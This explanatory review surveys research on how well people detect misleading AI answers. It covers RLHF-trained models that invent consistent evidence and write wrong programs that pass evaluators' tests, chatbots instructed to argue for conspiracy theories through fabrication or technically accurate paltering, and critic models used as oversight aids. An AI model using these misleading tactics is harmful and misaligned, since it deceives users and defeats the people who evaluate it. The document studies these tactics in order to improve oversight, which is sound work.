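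For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about QuALITY stories. The other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest APPS tests.

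| | Change in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judges' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so their increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, more often calling a wrong answer right with 100% confidence on the reading task and 75% confidence on the programming task.

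If about half of the answers were right, an evaluator who accepted every answer would be wrong about 50% of the time. An error rate of 58.5% would then mean that evaluators were more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Greater trust in the model can't explain this by itself.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators under the two reward models and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible evaluators didn't cause the result. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model's answers. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

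### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence fitted the answer, the argument stayed consistent and its fallacies were harder to see, so people lost many of the signs they had used to recognise a bad answer.

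When checking programs, evaluators often began by looking for common slips, such as code that fails on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separately named parts. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

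Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models gave more correct answers, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than additional training itself, caused the increase in misleading answers.

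### A dispute about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, is the most serious challenge to these results. They examined the original code and found that during training the reading model was usually given only about the first tenth of a passage. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 88.6% of the training questions as impossible to settle from the shortened ones. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The reading model was therefore in nearly the same position as one that can't work out the right answer, and could gain approval only by arguing better.

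Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and reproduced the original pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model also chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text. But when they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the training and may not apply to other models.

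Wen and colleagues stood by their claim in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with a version of their critique. They wrote that they had intended the reward to be flawed but hadn't intended or rewarded deception of people. They argued that raters with little time can't check long documents either, and that training software commonly shortens texts. The point about raters is reasonable, although the evaluators in their study could at least search the passage. The defence of shortening is weaker, because a chatbot that answers questions about a document has normally been given the document.

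Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their critique leaves those results largely intact. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. It is still uncertain how often ordinary RLHF produces answers like these. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the measured effects are probably much too large.

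The programming result may be less affected. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain that model. The result also comes from ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Rewarding the model when its program passes two easy tests also comes close to teaching it to pass the kind of test people write. Wen and colleagues defend this reward because it agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

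Both models were also much weaker than current chatbots, and stronger models could change the result in either direction. They would get more of these questions right, but might argue more convincingly for their wrong answers. Evaluators with more time would probably catch more errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit.

### A second model as critic

One way to help evaluators is to have another model point out possible flaws. This critic's role is like the second debater's, except that the critic doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. The hope is that people can confirm a specific flaw more easily than they can find it.

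Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether criticisms written by a language model help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one topic in a longer text, such as a story's setting. People listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Some also saw eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People who saw the criticisms reported about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by a model, compared with 54% for people without this help.

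More criticism isn't necessarily better, because people might accept flaws the model invented. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. The summary writers then checked which criticisms matched the intended flaw and which of the other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without AI criticisms | With AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
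| Found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

People made more criticisms, but the share that were valid hardly changed. Based on these figures, invalid criticisms per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, or roughly one extra invalid criticism for every two extra valid ones. Even with help, people missed the planted flaw in more than half of the summaries.

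McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied the same kind of help with code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and look things up. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review but found far fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to criticise code.

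McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews. The reviewers also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular software library works, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers note that the best programmers could surely beat these models, but the contractors were typical of those who evaluated ChatGPT's answers for training. Errors like the ones they missed could therefore have earned approval in real RLHF.

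The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but seldom added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people working alone. They contained fewer nonexistent or trivial problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by people working alone. Every program in these comparisons had a known bug, so the experiment can't show how often a critic would lead reviewers to think a correct program was faulty.

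CriticGPT also criticised answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the criticism in view, and 24% of the time found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without criticism, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison suggests that raters had missed many flaws, but it probably exaggerates how much the criticism helped them notice. The criticised answers may have been worse to begin with, because CriticGPT had selected them, and some people may have accepted unjustified criticism.

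Both studies also included errors that models had made on their own, but the tests of how often reviewers working alone found a known flaw used flaws that people had planted. Neither study tested whether critics become more or less useful once RLHF has made a model's errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of such aids have used subtle, misleading errors.

### Experts and AI-written proofs

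Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether expertise is enough to detect misleading answers, since a single false step can invalidate a proof that looks sound. Bad proofs from language models are also hard to recognise by their tone. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models tested on olympiad problems in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions.

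Direct measurements of how often experts miss flaws in such proofs are scarce. The closest comes from Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, who had 13 judges mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

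(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives a p of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. The judges marked 57% of the proofs as incorrect. If all their mistakes were overlooked errors, about 5% more of the proofs were flawed, and the miss rate would be about 8% (5 out of 62). The estimates of p and the miss rate are probably too low, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error agree with each other. The problems were also mostly at high-school level, and judges often had an official solution for comparison.

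After judges had evaluated several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them AI-written lists of possible problems, without verdicts. Judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Their verdicts didn't move significantly closer to those of the model that wrote the lists, so the judges don't seem to have simply deferred to it. But the researchers didn't measure whether judges missed fewer errors with the lists.

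Research-level proofs are harder to check, and solid figures on how often experts miss errors in them are lacking, though there are individual cases. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians called First Proof published ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared in print. Scientific American reported that in the group's own trials, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a proof that the company first believed was likely correct but judged incorrect after comments from outside mathematicians.

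For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists and had two or three of them referee each AI solution to a second set of problems. The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions called a key claim standard without justifying it, or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who judged these proofs by their general thoroughness could overlook these flaws. The exercise graded the AI systems, not the referees, so it doesn't show how often the referees missed errors.

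AI checkers can help experts, but they have some of the same weaknesses. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader that sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had the expected structure but a false central claim. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a newer model rated 12 of 17 flawed proofs as seriously defective, along with 2 of 13 that reviewers had described as correct. That is a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 15% (d′ of about 1.6), based on only 30 proofs. People can correct some of the false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors reported by an AI checker and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the checker had faulted sound proofs for omitting a case that the problem didn't require.

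Even a good checker may not save much work if flawed proofs are rare. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 papers a day, one of which is incorrect, and argues that having to check all 100 would defeat the purpose of automation. A checker with the rates from *SnapJudge* would have a 71% chance of flagging the incorrect paper, but would also flag about 15 of the 99 sound ones.

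### Machine-checked proof

Experts don't have to check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, because a small, well-tested program does it for them. Obfuscated arguments are hard to judge because a person has to find the one false step among hundreds. Lean removes this difficulty by rejecting any proof that contains a false step.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. For example, a theorem about "all networks" is less impressive if the formal definition of a network excludes the difficult cases. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes what was left for people to check in ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. Lean established the formal statements, but human reviewers had to compare them with the published theorems and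 separately judge whether the results were as new and important as OpenAI had suggested.

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reviews and found no confirmed error in any main result. One reviewer reported an apparent error in a formula but later withdrew the objection. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewer's reasoning was plausible but applied to a formula that wasn't in the proof. In another case, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because the written proof was too compressed to check fully. Such disagreements matter less when Lean has already checked the formal version, though they still affect whether people can understand the proof.

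The same method works for programs. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study tried only a few inputs, so a wrong program could pass by handling those correctly. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, but only for the property someone chose to prove. A program that provably sorts a list may still be wrong if the user also needed duplicates removed.

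## Language models instructed to argue for falsehoods

A model trained on human approval may mislead people without anyone intending it. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to argue for something false and compare people's beliefs before and after the argument. Because the same model can argue for either side, these experiments can also test whether people move further towards true conclusions than false ones, as they should if they are good at detecting misleading arguments.

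### Wrong labels and wrong explanations

A small 2022 study of news headlines by Danry's group could not show how much an AI's reasons mattered, because everyone who saw its verdict also saw a reason for it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) added a group who saw only the verdict. In this study, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. About half of them saw only a label saying that the headline was true or false, while the others also read an explanation. Around half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

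The explanations again came from GPT-3. The researchers had it write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, then filtered and checked the results, keeping one of each kind for 28 headlines. The explanations were therefore better than GPT-3's average output, though current models can write much better ones.

A preprint of the same work, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, about twice as many as the published paper. The preprint also counts a second group, who rated trivia statements instead of headlines. The published paper analyses only the headlines, and 589 people rating 20 headlines each gives its total of 11,780. (The preprint's own figures for the two groups, 589 and 610, add up to slightly more than 1,192.)

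One of the trivia examples is mislabeled. The researchers classified "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The explanation they classified as deceptive said the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so the false explanation was the one classified as honest, which mentioned a matte black paint. The researchers missed the error even though they were checking for this kind of mistake.

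These are the effects that Danry and colleagues report for headlines, in points on the five-point scale:

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label accounts for about 70% of the combined effect in both columns. A bare "true" or "false" from an AI was enough to mislead many people, and adding a false reason increased the effect. The figures seem to compare wrong labels with correct ones, rather than with no label, so they probably overstate how far a wrong label moves someone from their original opinion.

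In a comparison they had not planned, Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that false explanations may seem more novel. A simpler possibility is that someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little when an honest explanation confirms the doubt, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it.

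Participants noticed some bad reasoning. The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without the verdict being true. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by describing a bus tour with a different name, which wouldn't have shown that the organisation announced the event even if the tour had been real. Participants believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines that the AI called false, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant (−0.31, p = 0.13). This is encouraging but thin evidence that people can spot gaps in logic, and a deceptive explanation can avoid such gaps by inventing a fact that would imply the verdict.

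After reading deceptive explanations for false headlines, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject believed the headlines slightly more than other people did (0.18, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but they didn't test knowledge objectively, so people with real expertise may have done better. Scores on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers made no significant difference. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by labels without explanations, but trust didn't significantly increase the further effect of explanations.

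### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

GPT-3's explanations were a sentence or two long, and readers couldn't reply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested conversations with newer models in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People first named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

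The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They explicitly allowed models to invent evidence in the other three experiments. The fourth compared four of the most advanced models available at the time. The table omits one of them, GPT-5.2, because it mostly refused to argue for the theories.

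| | Change in belief after case for theory | Change in belief after case against | False claims in case for theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

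Arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for the theories. In the first two experiments, the arguments for and against moved people by about the same amount, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. In the fourth, Claude and Grok moved people somewhat further towards the theories than away from them, while Gemini moved people further away than towards. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard version tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

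Participants didn't seem to find the misleading chatbot suspicious. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments slightly stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and considered it about as unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more. The second experiment gave similar results, but in one analysis that pools all four experiments, the chatbot that argued against the theory got better ratings. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so a chatbot that argued against one was also contradicting them.

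Accurate arguments more often produced large changes in belief, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment found the same pattern. Accurate arguments more often persuaded people to give up a theory, while misleading ones more often persuaded them that it might be true. This analysis of the first experiment was unplanned, but the later result makes chance a less likely explanation.

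False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the misleading conversations, participants read that the chatbot had probably told them false things, and a second chatbot with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. One participant had begun 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction. Participants evidently hadn't become attached to their new beliefs. But the correction came within minutes, from a chatbot that had the exact claims to rebut, whereas people misled by an ordinary chatbot aren't told afterwards that it misled them.

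In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points with both Claude and Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. If so, an increase in someone's belief rating may overstate how willing they are to support the theory in public.

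### Misleading people with accurate claims

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the effect of its case for the theories by about two-thirds and left the case against them almost as strong as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't do as it was told. In 14.8% of them it made no real attempt to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it, so that belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect that the standard version had achieved. (The researchers had recruited the participants in each experiment separately, so the comparison is less secure than one between randomly assigned groups.)

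Only 5.9% of the claims in these conversations were clearly false, but belief rose anyway. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering. It could present suggestive facts without their context, or put true statements side by side so that they implied something false. For example, a chatbot could support the theory that the moon landings were faked by truthfully saying that NASA erased the original tapes of the first landing, but omitting that recordings of the television broadcast survive.

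GPT-4o also paltered when it was free to lie, and most of its claims for the theories were accurate. In the first two experiments, the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average. A reader who checked every claim in such a conversation would find few errors.

Even without an instruction to be truthful, GPT-5.2 went further than GPT-4o. It argued for the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and usually argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Developers can therefore prevent much of this misleading argument, but they don't always do so, as with the other three models in the experiment.

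### Belief change and detection

Participants seem to have treated the chatbot as a mediocre informant, trusting it about as much when it was misleading them as when it was right. In the first experiment, their average confidence in the theory rose from about 55% to about 69% after they heard the case for it. This raised the odds from 1.2 to 2.2, a factor of about 1.8. Someone who followed the rules of probability would make the same change after hearing from an informant who picks the right side about 64% of the time, because 0.64/0.36 is about 1.8. After the case against the theory, the odds fell by a factor of about 1.6, which corresponds to an informant who is right 62% of the time. These estimates are rough because the calculation treats an average as if it were one person.

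Even with this equal movement, some participants may have noticed something wrong. A participant might have recognised one claim as invented but found the next three convincing. Experiments are easier to interpret when participants have to give answers that are either right or wrong.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. (An earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) The questions, each with two possible answers, covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. One group answered alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. The partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew only that the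 partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

| Share of correct answers | Partner argued for right answer | Partner argued for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12 points and its misleading ones lowered it by 15, and both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders. Most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answer when Claude argued for it, but many would have known the right one anyway.

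Signal detection theory can separate what the quiz takers already knew from what they learned by judging the arguments. With Claude as partner, they rejected 55.1% of the wrong answers (hits) and 17.6% of the right ones (false alarms), which gives a d′ of about 1.06. If Claude had said nothing and they had answered as they did alone, they would have rejected 70.2% of the wrong answers and 29.8% of the right ones, which also gives a d′ of 1.06. So hearing Claude's arguments made quiz takers no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It only made them more willing to accept whichever answer Claude defended, which raised c, the measure of response bias, from 0 to 0.40.

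This result is approximate because the paper's figures for how often people gave the answer Claude argued for don't quite match the accuracies. Those figures would give a d′ of about 1.3, which would mean that people did learn a little from judging the arguments. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, the accuracies give a d′ of about 1.2 with the chatbot and 1.4 without it. Hearing the arguments therefore helped people slightly at most.

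In the debate research, by contrast, judges who questioned a single human adviser about a story reached a d′ of about 1.4 without knowing the story. They could demand quotations that the website had verified. The quiz takers had no comparable evidence, and the researchers had forbidden them to search the web.

Quiz takers became more careful with experience. The share of misled answers with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while acceptance of its truthful arguments didn't change significantly. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their agreement with its later arguments fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such fall with human persuaders. Noticing one clear mistake seems to make people more suspicious of a chatbot, but this protects them only if they know enough to recognise a mistake.

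### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, examined which features make a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The study can't show how often people accepted a false conclusion, because political opinions have no ground truth. But the researchers used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims that the models made.

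The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change on a 100-point scale. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

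Most of the claims (81%) were accurate, but the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all settings, models made an average of 5.6 claims per conversation and 16.0% of them were inaccurate, which is about one inaccurate claim per conversation. In the combination of settings that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, which is between six and seven.

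The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But the instruction to fabricate only slightly increased its inaccurate claims, so this was a weak test. Across all the settings, they found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones. They think the errors may be a by-product of having to produce many facts quickly, since a model may run out of good ones and start to make some up.

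This fits the results on conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but persuaded people at least as well, and Gemini persuaded many people although almost nine in ten of its claims for the theories were false. Readers seem to respond to how many relevant factual claims a chatbot makes, largely regardless of whether they are true. They also have little time to check them. In the first conspiracy experiment, a typical conversation took about five minutes and contained around 13 checkable claims about the theory, which left about 24 seconds per claim, including the time to read and reply.

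Chatbots also persuade mainly through facts when they argue for the truth. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI systems argue against conspiracy theories that people believed, and removed possible causes of the persuasion one at a time. Shorter answers worked about as well, and so did a single message instead of a conversation. The only change that substantially weakened the effect was forbidding the AI systems to use evidence and reasoning.

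### Whether people are gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to mislead than is commonly thought. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he reasons that people who were misled too often would have done better not to listen at all, so humans should have evolved ways of evaluating what they hear. He calls these "open vigilance". People compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether good arguments support it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, his book *Not Born Yesterday* argues that attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers nearly always fail.

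Several of the results support him. People had only limited trust in the chatbots, found some invalid explanations less convincing, and became warier of a chatbot after catching it in a mistake. Facts and reasons persuaded them more than flattery or stories did, as one would expect if people evaluate arguments.

But the experiments gave participants little basis for using any of Mercier's safeguards. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, so few of them had firm beliefs that the false claims would contradict. The arguments were relevant and often logically valid, with invented facts as premises. A chatbot also has no obvious motive to lie about the moon landings, and many people have found chatbots reliable on other subjects. Someone can therefore evaluate an argument carefully and still accept a false conclusion, because the only fault is in a premise they can't check. Mercier's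 evidence against general gullibility doesn't imply that people will detect this fault.

Warning people that an AI is biased can make it less persuasive even when it is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. ChatGPT changed their minds less when they had been led to think it was politically biased. A milder warning may have no effect. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't noticeably reduce its persuasiveness.

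### Persuasion outside the laboratory

The most common objection to these experiments is that they overstate AI's influence in real life. Participants are paid to read what the chatbot writes and, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, have been briefed and have given their consent, unlike in a real political campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that a chatbot's persuasiveness matters less than it seems, because getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is even harder. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, a saving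 too small to transform elections.

The effects also fade. In one of the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. People may return to their original opinion if they encounter other views or hear the chatbot's claims refuted.

These objections are strong when a campaign has to seek out its audience. They matter less when people choose to consult a chatbot, because they are already giving it their attention and often want an answer they can act on. For these users, the least realistic feature of the experiments is the instruction to mislead. A chatbot is normally meant to answer correctly, so they will encounter misleading arguments much less often than the participants did. They can also look up the answer, which Liu and colleagues prohibited. A search can expose invented evidence like that in the chemtrails conversation, if the user has some reason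 to doubt it. It is less likely to help with the moon-landing tapes, because the user would first learn that the tapes were erased, as the chatbot said.

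## How fluent wording and confident tone affect the noticing of chatbot errors

In ordinary use nobody tells a chatbot to mislead, and most of its answers may be right. But its wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones, so readers who judge an answer partly by how it reads will believe some errors because they are well written.

### Why people trust fluent and confident speakers

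Processing fluency is how easily someone reads and understands a text, and people tend to take this ease as a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to read. This shortcut is often reasonable, because familiar claims are easier to process, and a claim that someone has met many times is more likely to be true than one they have never heard.

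Fluency can also hide errors that people know enough to catch. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Hyunjin Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that people noticed the mistake more often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. However, the same font made them less likely to correctly answer a similar question with no mistake. The difficult print seems to have made people doubt their first thought, whether or not it was right.

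The confidence heuristic is the tendency to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. It works if speakers are more confident when they are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colleague is right 70% of the time and sounds sure of 80% of her right answers but only 30% of her wrong ones. When she sounds sure, the chance that she is right is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 86%

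A chatbot might also be right 70% of the time but sound sure of 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. Its confidence then doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a confident answer still has a 70% chance of being right. Someone who judges the chatbot as they would the colleague will be 86% sure of its confident answers, though only 70% of them are right.

Social pressures help keep people's confidence a useful sign of accuracy. A colleague who is often confidently wrong loses her reputation, and most people find it harder to write clearly about something they don't understand. These constraints don't apply to language models in the same way, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training even rewards confident guesses. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots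 present a new challenge. An essay in Scientific American uses the word "epistemia" for the resulting mistake of accepting plausible language as a substitute for truth.

### Experiments that change the presentation

Researchers can test these shortcuts by changing how an answer reads while keeping the answer the same. Mark Steyvers and colleagues did this with length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), showing people a model's answers with explanations and asking how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Judges in the debates about short stories also slightly preferred longer arguments.

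More persuasive wording seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions using either a model's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations did not change accuracy at any level of persuasiveness, although the researchers had expected more persuasive wording to make decisions worse. They did make people more likely to follow the model's predictions, both right and wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in the criterion (people's readiness to accept a prediction) rather than in their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

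iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes people screening real entries to a social-impact competition. An AI's recommendations improved the screeners' decisions when they came without reasons. When the same recommendations came with a written explanation, screeners followed them more often, but their decisions did not improve and they were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

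Persuasive wording also makes little difference to AI judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 14 models rejected fewer wrong answers when an explanation accompanied them. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation and by 12.5 with one written to persuade. Models may not respond as people do, but together these results suggest that an explanation can have most of its misleading effect without persuasive wording.

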